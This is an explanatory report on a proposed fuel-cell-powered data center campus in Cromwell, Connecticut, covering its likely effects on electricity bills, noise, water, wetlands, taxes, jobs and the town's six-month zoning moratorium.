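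Fralinger and Blanchard are right about the most direct effect. A 300 MW customer that bought all its power from the grid would compete with other customers for existing supply and might need new transmission lines, whose costs utilities spread over many customers. A campus with its own fuel cells would mostly avoid both problems. But Fralinger was speaking for a developer, and neither he nor Blanchard addressed every way that costs can reach other customers.

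One way the campus could raise electricity bills is by raising the price of gas. Gas plants set New England's wholesale electricity price for much of the year, so more competition for gas can raise the price of all the electricity on the market. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, does not appear to have published an estimate of the campus's effect on prices. For scale, an increase of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would add 70 cents to the monthly bill of a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month, and about $27 million a year to bills across Connecticut. The real effect could be smaller or larger, and would probably come mostly from a few cold weeks.

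Backup power from the grid could also raise other customers' bills. If the campus could draw 300 MW whenever its fuel cells failed, the utility would need wires big enough to carry it and the region would need power plants ready to supply it, even if the campus hardly ever used them. Other customers would pay part of that cost unless the campus paid for the standby service in full. A connection only big enough for the offices would remove most of this risk.

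Global Common's phrase "auxiliary loads" could mean either arrangement, or something in between. If those loads include cooling and total a fifth of the computers' power use, the campus could need about 60 MW from the grid. Residents could judge the effect on their bills better from the size of the proposed grid connection than from the size of the fuel cell plant, but the connection's size is unconfirmed.

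The owner could also start the campus on its own power and ask for more from the grid later, perhaps because gas had become expensive, the fuel cells had worn out faster than expected, or the 20-year pipeline contract had ended. By then the town would have a large employer or taxpayer that needed the connection, and regulators might find it hard to refuse.

In 2026, state lawmakers tried to address these risks with House Bill 5469, which covered customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. Those that connected to the grid would have had to contract for enough new generation to cover all their expected use, plus a reserve, and to guarantee ten years of payment for at least 85 percent of the service they requested. The state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA), which sets utility rates, would have had to consider whether the terms protected other customers. Lawmakers evidently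 thought that a data center with its own power could still impose costs on its neighbors. The utilities' terms would also have had to account for the effects of large customers with private generation on the shared wires, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis HB 5469* (2026).

The Energy and Technology Committee approved the bill 26–0 in March, but it died on May 6, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Colocated Electric Suppliers And Large Electric Load Customers* (2026). PURA can still use its general powers over rates, but Cromwell can't count on the bill's specific protections.

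Lawmakers had also considered ordering a study by PURA, ISO New England and other agencies of how large data centers would affect grid reliability. The Day's *Legislature seeks data center study; Concerns raised over delays* reported that opponents said the study would delay important development. It is unconfirmed whether anyone carried out the study.

Renewable energy credits affect bills less directly. At $34 each, 2.63 million credits would bring the campus about $89 million a year. The state sets how many credits electricity suppliers must buy, and suppliers pass the cost on to customers. Because the state sets that amount, new credits from Cromwell would tend to lower the price of credits instead of adding to bills. The drawback is that customers' money would go to a plant that runs on gas, and wind and solar projects would earn less.

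Bills could therefore rise even if the campus makes nearly all its own power, but the claim that they would rise sharply has little support. The risk would be much greater if Global Common or a later owner wanted a large grid connection.

### The state's limits on private power

Lee Hoffman, chairman of the law firm Pullman & Comley, said parts of Connecticut law can complicate pairing a data center with its own power source, according to Hartford Business Journal's *CT considers bring your own power model for data center development*. The article does not identify the provisions, but state documents suggest three likely candidates.

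One is the licensing of companies that sell electricity. Connecticut's rules for retail suppliers are written for companies that sell to the public over the grid. They generally require a supplier to post financial security, join the New England Power Pool (the association of companies in the region's electricity market), follow ISO New England's rules and offer prices that vary by time of day. Many of these requirements make little sense for a plant with one customer next door. House Bill 5469 would have created a separate license for such plants and let PURA waive many of the usual requirements.

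Whether this matters in Cromwell could depend on who owns the computers and the fuel cells. A company that owned both would be making electricity for itself. If Global Common or a fuel cell manufacturer kept the power plant and sold electricity to tenants, it would look more like a supplier. Global Common is still open to several kinds of partnership, so it may not yet know which arrangement it would have.

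Customers who generate their own electricity may also owe a fee. Utility bills include charges for energy conservation and other public programs, and customers who leave the grid stop paying them. State law generally requires those customers to make up the lost revenue with a fee that PURA sets. The fee protects other customers, but it could raise the campus's energy cost above the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Global Common hopes to stay under. It is unclear how the fee would apply to a new campus that had never bought its main supply from the grid.

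The last is a size limit. The Colchester plant qualified as a "customer-side" resource, a category for generators of up to 65 MW on a customer's own property. The staff relied on that limit in concluding that the plant met the state's standards. Cromwell's full campus would be more than four times the limit, though the fuel cells for its 40 MW first phase could fit within it. A plant over the limit would probably face a fuller review by the Siting Council.

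By 2025, Nevada, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah had made private power easier for data centers, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025). Hoffman pointed to New Hampshire, where an "off-grid" provider can avoid full utility regulation if it does not rely on existing transmission or distribution lines. A similar law in Connecticut might not cover Cromwell's plan, since Global Common wants some power from the grid.

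Connecticut has not followed them. *2026 Acts Affecting Energy and Utilities* (Hansen, 2026) summarizes the year's main energy laws for the legislature, and none of those laws created a license for private suppliers or special terms for very large customers. Global Common would have to work within the existing rules or persuade lawmakers to change them.

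## Are the worries about noise, water and nearby homes and schools sound?

Noise is the best-founded of these worries. With ordinary cooling equipment and no special soundproofing, a 300 MW campus could exceed Connecticut's nighttime noise limits at homes 1,000 feet away, though careful design could make it much quieter. Water use could range from about 2 percent to more than 200 percent of what Cromwell's residents use, depending on the cooling system, which Global Common has not disclosed. The distances to the nearest homes and schools are unconfirmed.

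### What residents and the developer have said

One resident gave Pennello a list that included noise and water, and parents had already raised concerns about the data center with the school board. The morning after the hearing, Ziffer (2026) argued in *Make CT a noise control leader again* that noise is the data center by-product most likely to "corrode people's lives."

Global Common has published little that addresses these worries. Its project page covers the gas supply and the price of power in some detail but does not mention noise, cooling, wetlands or the distance to any home. Leaving most of the land open and ending the gravel trucking, as the company promises, would be real benefits, but mostly for the site's appearance and for traffic.

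### Where the noise would come from

Most data center noise comes from cooling. Fans run day and night to move air through the building and across outdoor cooling units. Many sites also have chillers, large refrigeration machines with compressors. Transformers hum at 120 hertz (cycles per second), twice the frequency of the American power supply. Any diesel generators on the campus would be loud but would run only during tests and power failures.

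The fuel cells would be quieter than engines or turbines. FuelCell Energy, the Danbury manufacturer, says a 2.5 MW block produces 62 dBA, mainly a steady hum from pumps and blowers. A dBA is a decibel adjusted for the human ear, which hears middle and high pitches better than low ones. The company compares 62 dBA to normal conversation and says it is safe for long-term exposure. That is a fair point about hearing damage, but a constant hum could still disturb people sleeping nearby.

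Connecticut's regulations limit noise at the boundary of residential land. The limits depend on the kind of property the noise comes from and on whether it is day or night (10 p.m. to 7 a.m.). They drop by 5 dBA if the noise contains an audible tone, such as a whine or a hum at one pitch.

| Source of the noise | Day | Night | Night, with an audible tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial property | 61 dBA | 51 dBA | 46 dBA |
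| Commercial property | 55 dBA | 45 dBA | 40 dBA |

Which row would apply is unconfirmed. A data center resembles an office building in some ways, but a 300 MW power plant on the same land makes the industrial limits more likely to apply. Whether Cromwell has its own noise ordinance is also unconfirmed.

### A worked example

Decibels are logarithmic, so they don't add like ordinary numbers. Two identical machines are 3 decibels louder than one, and ten are 10 decibels louder, which most people hear as about twice as loud. In open air, sound from a compact source falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. For N identical machines, each producing level L₀ at distance d₀, the level at a greater distance d is roughly:

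L = L₀ + 10 log₁₀(N) − 20 log₁₀(d/d₀)

The distance to the nearest home is unconfirmed, so the example has to assume one. If the site were square and the buildings stood in the middle, the empty margin around them would be about 550 feet wide. The middle of a large equipment yard would be farther from the boundary than that, so 1,000 feet is a reasonable figure to try.

FuelCell Energy's 62 dBA figure also means little without a distance, because a machine sounds far louder at 10 feet than at 100. The table uses both distances. It also includes 200 large air-cooled chillers, enough to remove 300 MW of heat, at a typical 70 dBA each from 30 feet.

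| | Fuel cells, if 62 dBA is the level at 10 feet | Fuel cells, if 62 dBA is the level at 100 feet | Chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 62 | 62 | 70 |
| All the machines | +21 (120 blocks) | +21 (120 blocks) | +23 (200 chillers) |
| Distance, out to 1,000 feet | −40 | −20 | −30 |
| Level at the home's boundary | 43 dBA | 63 dBA | 63 dBA |

The fuel cells would meet both ordinary night limits at 43 dBA, but at 63 dBA they would exceed the industrial limit by 12 decibels and the commercial limit by 18. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from the measuring distance, which a buyer could easily ask the manufacturer for.

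The chillers would probably be the bigger problem. Quieter fans, sound barriers and buildings placed between the machines and the homes can often reduce the noise by 10 to 20 decibels. That would lower 63 dBA to between 43 and 53, which might meet the industrial limit but would probably be too high for the strictest commercial one. Some data centers can also run without chillers for most or all of the year, although they still need fans.

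The formula gives only a first estimate. Soft ground and the air absorb some sound, so real levels are often lower. But on still, clear nights, a layer of warm air above cooler air can bend sound back toward the ground, so it travels farther. A strip of trees helps less than people expect, because leaves don't stop much low-pitched sound. The open space along Geer Street would reduce noise mainly by adding distance.

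A 40 MW first phase would be about 9 decibels quieter than the full 300 MW campus at the same distance. It could therefore pass a noise test comfortably even if the finished campus would fail, so the commission would need a noise study of the full campus before approving the first phase.

### Why a hum can disturb people within the limit

The dBA scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound. It subtracts 26 decibels from a deep hum at 63 hertz, so a hum that measures 70 decibels without the adjustment counts as only 44 dBA. That is just within Connecticut's commercial night limit, though most people would hear the hum clearly in a quiet place.

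Low-pitched sound also passes through walls and windows more easily than high-pitched sound. A closed window can block most of a fan's hiss but leave the hum, which may be all a person hears in bed. Traffic usually thins out late at night while servers keep running, so the hum stands out most when people are trying to sleep. The World Health Organization's 2009 night noise guidelines for Europe recommended an average of no more than 40 decibels outside homes at night, which is 11 decibels below Connecticut's limit for industrial noise.

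Connecticut's lower limit for noise with audible tones addresses part of this problem, but it may not apply to a broad rumble with no single pitch. A town can limit that kind of noise by setting separate limits for each frequency band, or by adding a limit in dBC, a scale that counts low sounds almost in full.

Some people who live near data centers elsewhere also say a constant low-frequency vibration is ruining their health and homes, according to The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026). Their accounts are good evidence that the noise can be very unpleasant, but weaker evidence that it causes particular illnesses. Showing that would require measuring the noise in their homes and comparing their health with that of similar people who live farther away.

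Neighbors of a Markley Group data center in a residential part of Lowell, Massachusetts, call the big black building "the Dungeon" and complain of noise, fumes, dust and water mist, according to RTL Today's *Noise, fumes, dust, and water mist* (2026). Cromwell's site has more room for a buffer than a city block does, but it would also hold far more equipment than most urban data centers.

The Vineland data center is a closer match. WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center* reports that residents have protested over noise and emissions while the project is still under construction. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the developer, DataOne, says the sounds come only from construction, break no noise ordinance and will not be a problem once the site is complete. DataOne planned to finish by the end of 2026, so sound measurements in Vineland could soon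 be more useful to Cromwell than either side's predictions.

Someone also has to enforce the limits. Ziffer wants Connecticut to bring back and fund its Office of Noise Control. Without one, a town would probably have to hire its own acoustic consultant or rely on one the developer pays. If its regulations let it attach such a condition to an approval, Cromwell could require continuous sound monitoring at the boundary, with the readings made public.

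### How cooling uses water

In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building flows through an outdoor tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away, much as sweat cools skin. The owner must replace the water that evaporates. Its minerals stay behind, so the owner must also regularly drain some of the remaining water and replace it with fresh water.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the servers. If that liquid is cooled by outdoor radiators with fans, called dry coolers, or by air-cooled chillers, the site needs little water after the first filling. But the term "closed-loop" can be misleading, because some data centers have a sealed loop inside the building and cool it with an evaporative tower outside, which can still use a great deal of water. DataOne has promised Vineland a closed loop that recycles water, and residents there would need to know what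 cools the loop.

Saving water usually takes more electricity, because compressors and extra fans have to do the cooling that evaporation would otherwise do. Those machines also make noise, so neighbors could end up with less water use but more noise. If dry cooling took an extra 30 MW on average, a tenth of the computers' load, the campus's fuel cells would emit more carbon dioxide to supply it.

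The penalty is smaller in Connecticut than in hot places because outdoor air is cool enough to provide most of the cooling for much of the year. It is also shrinking because some newer AI servers accept cooling liquid as warm as 113°F, which dry coolers can supply without compressors even on a hot New England afternoon.

Global Common has not said which cooling system it would use. The April LoopNet listing mentions the Northeast's climate and "heat recovery systems" as ways to lower operating costs. Heat recovery could mean using the fuel cells' hot exhaust to drive absorption chillers, which make cold water from heat instead of electricity. That would save power, but absorption chillers must release more heat than electric ones and usually do so through evaporative towers. The listing is therefore weak evidence that the data center would use more water.

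### How much water 300 MW would need

Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. At a constant 300 MW, the computers would produce 7.2 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Removing it all by evaporation would take 10.8 million liters of water a day, or about 2.9 million gallons. Replacing the drained water could bring the total to about 3.6 million gallons a day.

Few data centers evaporate water that heavily all year. In 2025, Amazon reported that its data centers averaged 0.15 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and Microsoft reported an average of 0.30. Those averages include sites that evaporate water only in hot weather and sites that evaporate almost none.

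For comparison, Cromwell's 14,363 residents use about 1.1 million gallons of water a day at home, assuming a typical 75 gallons each.

| Cooling for 300 MW | Gallons per day | Compared with household use in Cromwell |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation all year | 2.9 to 3.6 million | 2.6 to 3.3 times as much |
| At Microsoft's average rate | 570,000 | About half |
| At Amazon's average rate | 285,000 | About a quarter |
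| Closed loop with dry cooling | Perhaps 20,000 or less | About 2 percent |

The last row draws on Project Jupiter, a much larger data center campus planned in New Mexico. Its developers say cooling will use around 20,000 gallons of water a day, according to Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental news site. The top row fits a Harvard Kennedy School description, quoted by GBH News (2026), of hyperscale data centers that "consume millions of gallons of water a day." Both can be true because they describe different cooling systems.

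The Cromwell Fire District supplies the town's public water, but its spare capacity is unconfirmed. It would need enough to meet the campus's demand on the hottest day of the year. A yearly average could look harmless even if the site used no water in January and more than 2 million gallons a day in a July heat wave, when residents are also watering gardens.

The campus would need a state permit to pump that much water from its own wells. Connecticut generally requires one for taking more than 50,000 gallons a day from a river or the ground, and the state reviews the effect on other users. Treated wastewater might be an alternative, since the Mattabassett District's regional sewage plant is in Cromwell, but Global Common has announced no plan to use it.

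### Water for the fuel cells

Project Jupiter also shows why estimates of a campus's water use should include power generation as well as cooling. The gas power systems first planned there would have used nearly a million gallons of water a day, about 50 times as much as the cooling that the developers emphasized. The developers later proposed fuel cells, which they said would use less water, but a critic told Oil & Gas Watch that the developers had not explained how much less.

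Cromwell's fuel cells could use very little water. The solid oxide type that Bloom Energy makes needs water to start up and then reuses the steam from its own reaction. The carbonate type that FuelCell Energy makes normally takes in some water while it runs. FuelCell Energy says its systems use less water than a conventional gas plant and that it can make them "water neutral," as it did for Toyota at the Port of Long Beach, California. But a 300 MW gas plant with cooling towers might consume 1.4 million gallons a day, so a system that uses less could still use a lot for Cromwell.

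The Connecticut Siting Council ruled in November 2023 that the fuel cells planned for the Colchester data center met the state's air and water quality standards and would not have a substantial adverse environmental effect. That is a good sign for the technology, but the council was reviewing a much smaller power plant and did not decide how to cool a 300 MW campus.

### Homes and schools

Part of Geer Street is residential, so some homes are probably close to the site. Their distance from the machinery would depend on the layout. For example, putting fuel cells in the northeastern corner could leave a wide buffer on one side of the property and a narrow one on another. Moving a noise source from 1,000 feet away to 500 adds 6 decibels, so leaving two thirds of the land empty would not by itself protect every house from noise.

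For schools, the noise concern weakens fairly quickly with distance. The 63 dBA in the example would fall to about 55 at half a mile. Closed windows typically remove 20 to 25 decibels, leaving 30 to 35 in a classroom, which is within the usual American standard of 35 for an empty classroom. The noise could still be noticeable on a playground or with the windows open. A school much closer than half a mile would warrant its own study, especially if the data center's owner tested diesel generators during school hours.

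### Wetlands and wildlife

The extent of wetlands on the site is unconfirmed, but there is reason to expect some nearby. In 2006, the state and the town were considering a 456-acre industrial park on both sides of Route 3, between Interstate 91 and Route 99. The Connecticut Department of Economic and Community Development's *Notice of Scoping for Cromwell Industrial Park* lists "wetland mitigation as needed" in the plans. Geer Street meets Route 3, but it is unconfirmed whether the data center site lies inside the area proposed for the park.

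Connecticut defines inland wetlands by their soil, so a field that looks dry for most of the year can count as one. A developer who wants to fill, drain or build in a wetland needs a permit from the town's wetlands agency, even if the zoning allows the project by right. If the project could cause significant harm, the agency must consider whether a feasible and prudent alternative would cause less. The developer might find it hard to argue that a building had to go in a wetland on a site with 106 acres to spare.

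The earlier petition against the Geer Street warehouse, *Citizens against Project Donkey Kong*, said the nursery land was habitat for hundreds of species. That number is plausible for a large open site if it includes common birds and insects. The claim would carry more legal weight if a survey found species that the state lists as endangered or threatened. A data center would destroy less habitat on ground already dug up for gravel than in untouched woods.

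### Traffic and what else could go there

Global Common has not published an estimate of construction traffic. Hauling a one-foot layer of soil, gravel or concrete for the 53 acres it wants to build on would take about 5,700 truckloads at 15 cubic yards each, or 23 loads every working day for a year. Gravel already on the site could replace some deliveries. If the company built the campus in stages, residents could live next to construction and a working data center at the same time. Connecticut's noise limits generally exempt construction, so it would be up to the town to set working hours and truck routes.

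Traffic would probably be light after construction, since a data center receives few deliveries once its equipment is in place. The million-square-foot warehouse once proposed on Geer Street would have brought perhaps 1,400 vehicle trips a day for as long as it operated, based on rates that traffic engineers commonly use.

The land is also unlikely to stay empty if the proposal fails. LoopNet lists it as industrially zoned. Whether its BP zone allows warehouses or factories by right is unconfirmed, but a business district normally permits some large buildings, and a factory could bring its own noise and trucks. A data center would bring less traffic than many of those uses but more noise at night, when most offices and some factories shut down.

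If the by-right letter is accurate and the old rules apply, the commission could refuse the campus over noise only if the site plan failed to meet a standard in the zoning regulations. The fuel cells complicate this because the Siting Council's authority over power plants generally overrides local zoning. The town might review the noise from the cooling equipment while the state reviewed the noise from the fuel cells, even though nearby residents would hear both together.

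## What would the town gain in taxes and jobs?

If Cromwell taxed a $1 billion data center like any other business, it would collect about $14 million a year on average, more than a quarter of what it now raises in property tax. But state law lets a data center of that size replace the tax with a fee negotiated with the town, and the fee could be much smaller. The data center would probably have dozens of permanent jobs, or at most a few hundred.

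### What supporters have promised

Global Common has published no estimate of taxes or jobs for Cromwell. Its project page and the LoopNet listing are sales material for tenants and investors, who care more about the price of power. At least one person spoke for the project on December 3, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone gave figures to the commission.

Supporters of data centers elsewhere in Connecticut have made a fuller economic case. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association, the state's main business lobby, told lawmakers in February that data center investments support construction, long-term employment and a larger local tax base, according to the *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the General Assembly's Energy and Technology Committee. Naugatuck's mayor, Pete Hess, said data centers would help his town significantly. A data center also adds no children to the local schools,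 which are usually the largest cost in a Connecticut town's budget.

When the developer NE Edge wanted to build a data center beside the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, opponents argued that taxes and jobs weren't the main issue. "This is about the health and safety of the residents of Waterford," Lynn MacMorrow told a meeting full of union workers, according to The Day's *Union workers, Waterford residents debate plan for data center* (2023). She had a point, because every taxpayer in a town shares the revenue, but the noise affects the people who live closest.

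### How Cromwell would tax a data center

A Connecticut assessor estimates a property's market value and takes 70 percent of it as the assessed value. The assessed values of all taxable property in a town add up to its grand list. The mill rate is the tax due per $1,000 of assessed value, so the yearly bill is:

tax = market value × 0.70 × mill rate ÷ 1,000

At Cromwell's mill rate of 27.33, that comes to about 1.9 percent of market value. The town has a grand list of about $1.91 billion and levies $51.0 million in property tax, according to CCM. Land and buildings account for $41.3 million of the tax, and vehicles for $4.5 million. The other $5.2 million comes from personal property, mostly business equipment such as machines, furniture and computers.

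A data center would change that balance, because its computers often cost more than the building. The computers also lose value quickly. Owners typically replace the equipment every three to five years, GeekWire reported. State officials thought one planned Connecticut data center might spend $100 million or more on new and updated equipment every four years, according to Hartford Business Journal's *In a crowded pond CT goes fishing for data centers*.

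### A worked example

The cost of the Cromwell campus is unconfirmed, so this example assumes a round $1 billion, with $400 million for land and buildings and $600 million for computers. The full campus would probably cost more, since Cigna is investing $386 million in its Windsor data center alone.

The example assumes that land and buildings hold their value, while the computers are worth 95 percent of their cost in the first year, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. Connecticut assessors use similar schedules. The example leaves out the fuel cells because the state exempts some on-site renewable generators from property tax and may exempt these too. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

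| Year | Tax on land and buildings | Tax on computers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 18.6 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Average | 7.7 | 6.8 | 14.4 |

If the town planned its budget around the first year's $18.6 million, it would be $8.6 million short by the fifth year. New computers would then raise the tax again. If the owner replaced 20% of the computers each year, the town's income would be steadier and close to the average.

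If Cromwell kept its spending the same, an extra $14.4 million would let it cut the mill rate from 27.33 to about 21.4. The yearly tax on a home worth $311,300, the town median, would fall from about $5,960 to $4,670, saving the owner roughly $1,290. The real saving might be smaller, because Connecticut gives less school aid to towns with more taxable property, and Cromwell could lose some of the roughly $6.2 million it now receives. Homeowners near Geer Street could still lose money overall. If noise lowered the value of a median-value home there by 5 percent, the loss would equal about 12 years of tax savings.

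The town's net gain would also be smaller if another business would otherwise use the land. A $150 million warehouse, for example, would bring in about $2.9 million a year in taxes.

All of this depends on somebody building the computing half of the project. In New Britain, a developer proposed a data center paired with a fuel cell plant. By February 2026, the fuel cell project had advanced but construction of the data center had not begun, according to the Hartford Business Journal.

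### The 2021 exemptions

A law that Governor Lamont supported could eliminate all the revenue in that table. In the Connecticut Office of the Governor's *Governor Lamont applauds House approval of legislation promoting development of data centers* (2021), he called data centers "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" for the state.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 588n* lets the owner, operator or tenant of a planned data center apply to the state's economic development commissioner for an exemption agreement. The length of the agreement depends on the size of the investment in the data center.

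| Location | Investment for 20 years of exemptions | Investment for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise zone or federal opportunity zone | $50 million | $200 million |
| Anywhere else | $200 million | $400 million |

The data center has five years to reach the 20-year threshold. A $1 billion project would meet the 30-year requirement anywhere in Connecticut.

The property tax exemption covers land, buildings, servers, networking equipment, and generators and other equipment that protect the computers from a power interruption. The state also gives up sales tax on equipment, some services and all the electricity the data center uses. At Connecticut's 6.35 percent rate, the state, rather than Cromwell, would lose about $38 million in sales tax each time the owner replaced $600 million of computers.

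Later owners and tenants keep the exemptions for the rest of the term. That could make the Cromwell site more valuable to a buyer if Global Common sold it before building.

The commissioner must approve each application for the exemptions. The law defines a qualifying data center as one that centralizes information on "a particular business or classification or body of knowledge." That definition fits an insurer's data center better than a campus that runs AI for many customers, so it might give the commissioner a reason to refuse such a campus.

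### What a host fee would change

A data center owner must sign a host municipality fee agreement with the town before starting construction. The fee replaces property tax, but the law sets no minimum or formula for it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis HB 6514* (2021) states that it was unclear what the fee was for or what the agreement had to contain.

The town therefore gets whatever it can negotiate. CT Mirror reported in 2021 that most of these agreements set a flat yearly payment well below the ordinary tax. In Cromwell, the Town Council would probably have to approve the terms, which would give it a say over the project even though it has no vote on zoning.

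If the council refused to sign, the developer could presumably give up the exemptions and pay the ordinary tax. But the law's definition of a qualifying data center does not mention whether the owner wants an exemption. Read literally, the law might stop any such data center from starting construction without the town's signature. No court appears to have ruled on that reading.

NE Edge agreed to pay Waterford $231 million over 30 years, an average of $7.7 million a year, for a data center that would use 200 to 300 MW, according to The Day's *Waterford residents criticize lack of information about data center*. Applied to the $1 billion example, a Waterford-sized fee would change the result as follows:

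| | Ordinary property tax | Exemption with a Waterford-sized fee |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | $14.4 million | $7.7 million |
| Over 30 years | $433 million | $231 million |
| Yearly saving on the median home | About $1,290 | About $880 |

The fee would replace just over half the tax on a $1 billion campus but less than a fifth of the tax on a $3 billion one. With inflation at 2.5 percent a year, the last payment of a flat fee would also buy only about half as much as the first. In return, the town would have a predictable income that did not drop as the computers aged.

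In Bozrah, a town of under 2,500 people, NE Edge offered $3.5 million a year for a data center of nearly a million square feet. First Selectman Glenn Pianka said in The Commercial Record's *Lawmakers bet on data centers gets traction* (2023) that this was more than a third of the town's budget. The offer was about $3.50 per square foot a year, compared with just over $5 in Waterford. Because the same developer offered the two towns quite different rates, Cromwell would have good reason to hire its own appraiser before agreeing to a figure.

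Besides payments, Waterford's fee agreement called for NE Edge to carry out a noise analysis. *History supporting our concerns*, a chronology by the project's opponents, dates the signing by town officials and the company to March 17, 2021. The correct year is almost certainly 2023, since the town began discussing the agreement that February. The project has since stalled, so the $231 million is still only promised.

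If a data center breaks its agreement with a town, the law gives the owner 180 days to fix the problem after the town gives notice. If the owner fails, the agreement ends and the ordinary property tax becomes due from the date of the violation, with the debt attached to the property.

### The failed repeal and the governor's position

In February 2026, the Energy and Technology Committee introduced Senate Bill 245, which would have barred new applications for the data center tax exemptions starting July 1 (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Eliminating Certain Tax Incentives for Data Centers*, 2026). The committee approved the bill on March 17 and sent it to the finance committee (Connecticut General Assembly, *Bill History*, 2026). It died in May without a vote in either chamber.

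Lawmakers said interest faded once it became clear that expensive electricity was keeping developers away, CT Mirror reported. But by April, before the session ended, Global Common was advertising a campus designed to avoid those prices.

Some critics of the repeal wanted to narrow the exemptions instead. Hess would have kept them for data centers that normally run without grid power, use no public water for cooling and limit diesel generators to emergencies. Cromwell's campus might meet those conditions, depending on the cooling system and backup power that Global Common chooses.

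John Matheson of ReNew Developers, who plans the small data center in Bristol, suggested ending the exemption for land and buildings and replacing host fees with an up-front payment of $100,000 per megawatt. For 300 MW, the payment would be $30 million, on top of the $7.7 million a year in the example. He also wanted to limit the program to data centers under 50 MW, which would favor companies like his and exclude Cromwell's full campus.

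The exemptions remain available, according to the Connecticut Department of Economic and Community Development's *Office of Data Infrastructure Administration and Security*. Lawmakers could reconsider them in the 2027 session, which runs from January to early June, about when Cromwell's moratorium ends. They could therefore change the law before Global Common can apply to the town.

The tax breaks became an issue in the 2026 governor's race. Lamont's Republican opponent, Ryan Fazio, promised to repeal them and attacked a $17 million subsidy for Cigna. Lamont defended that subsidy but said of larger projects, "We've said no to all those hyperscalers" (Craven, 2026, *Should data centers get tax breaks?*).

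It is unclear how that affects Cromwell. Lamont told reporters in September that the state could consider projects with their own power and water case by case, after a review by its utility regulator, PURA. He gave hydroelectric, fusion and small nuclear plants as examples of acceptable power, but did not mention fuel cells that run on gas. According to Roman, he also said towns had the right to refuse a data center through zoning. He has made no confirmed statement about the Cromwell project itself.

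### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. When Connecticut created the exemptions, officials expected well over 1,000 construction jobs at each site. Lehman, then the state's economic development commissioner, estimated 25 to 50 permanent jobs per project, according to Connecticut Public's *Will Connecticut’s Race To Attract Data Centers Pay Off?* (2021).

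Employment at existing data centers supports that estimate. In 2024, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. Building one employed about 1,500 people at the peak. Waterford's planned 1.5 million square feet would equal six such buildings, which would employ about 300 permanent workers at the same rate. AI equipment fits more computing into each square foot, so the number of permanent jobs in Cromwell could be well below that.

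Industry figures can make the effect look much larger. According to GeekWire, a report that an industry group commissioned from the consulting firm PwC counted nearly 9,000 data center jobs in Washington State in 2023 and another 39,000 indirect jobs. These include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their pay. Most of the indirect jobs could be far from the host town, and their number depends heavily on the economic model.

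Construction would still benefit the workers hired for it. On Global Common's schedule, it could last more than two years, or longer if the company built in stages. Some workers would return every few years to replace computers and worn-out fuel cell parts.

It is unclear how many of the workers would live in Cromwell. A supporter of the Waterford project promised that one in four construction workers would come from Waterford. A quarter of 1,000 workers would be 250 people, which could be a large share of the Cromwell residents who work in construction. The council could ask for local hiring in a host fee agreement, but a more realistic target would probably cover the surrounding region and include training for the permanent jobs.

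## What does the six-month moratorium stop, and what does it leave open?

The moratorium should keep Global Common from applying to the Planning and Zoning Commission until about June 2027. What the commission does in that time matters more to the company than the delay. In Connecticut, filing an application locks in the zoning rules in force that day, so Cromwell has to adopt any new rules for the project before the company applies. The moratorium gives the town six months to do that. It probably doesn't stop the state from approving the fuel cells in the meantime.

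### The terms

The adopted wording of the moratorium is unconfirmed, and news reports give little detail beyond the six-month length that Moritz reported. The moratorium's stated purpose may differ from the aim Moritz and Lockhart described, which was to stall the project.

| Term | What is known | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months | Courts are more tolerant of short pauses |
| Start and end | Unconfirmed; if it runs for six full months, it ends no earlier than June 3, 2027 | An application filed before the start falls under the old rules |
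| Definition and size threshold | Unconfirmed | The definition may or may not include the fuel cells |
| What it bars | Unconfirmed; moratoriums usually bar the town from accepting applications as well as approving them | If the town can still accept an application, the developer can try to lock in the old rules |
| Stated purpose | Unconfirmed | A court would compare the length of the pause with its purpose |
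| Extension | Unconfirmed | The commission could probably extend it, but only after another hearing |

The end date depends on when the moratorium took effect. A zoning change in Connecticut can't take effect until the town has filed a copy with the town clerk and published notice of the decision in a newspaper. The town must publish that notice within 15 days, which for a December 3 vote means by December 18. A six-month moratorium that started on December 18 would end on June 18.

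Wording from other towns suggests the choices Cromwell's commission had. The Town of Morris text bars the planning and zoning commission and "any other municipal land use authority" from accepting, processing, hearing or approving an application for a data center. It exempts small server rooms that only serve another business. Groton's commission set a threshold of 5,000 square feet after considering a separate definition for hyperscale centers, according to CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2022). A 300 MW campus would exceed almost any threshold.

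New Haven's proposal also covers the conversion of existing buildings, according to Hartford Business Journal's *New Haven weighs 12-month moratorium on data center development*. That matters much more in a city with many old offices and factories than it does on Geer Street. The Town of Plymouth avoided any argument over when its moratorium on large solar projects starts and ends by writing both dates into the text: November 15, 2025, and November 15, 2026.

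### Where the commission gets the power

Connecticut's main zoning statute, section 8-2 of the General Statutes, lets a commission regulate the use of land but doesn't mention moratoriums. In *Arnold Bernhard & Co. v. Planning and Zoning Commission* (1984), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the statute still allows them and upheld a nine-month moratorium on business development in Westport. The court reasoned that a commission with the power to write rules can also pause development for a reasonable time while it writes them.

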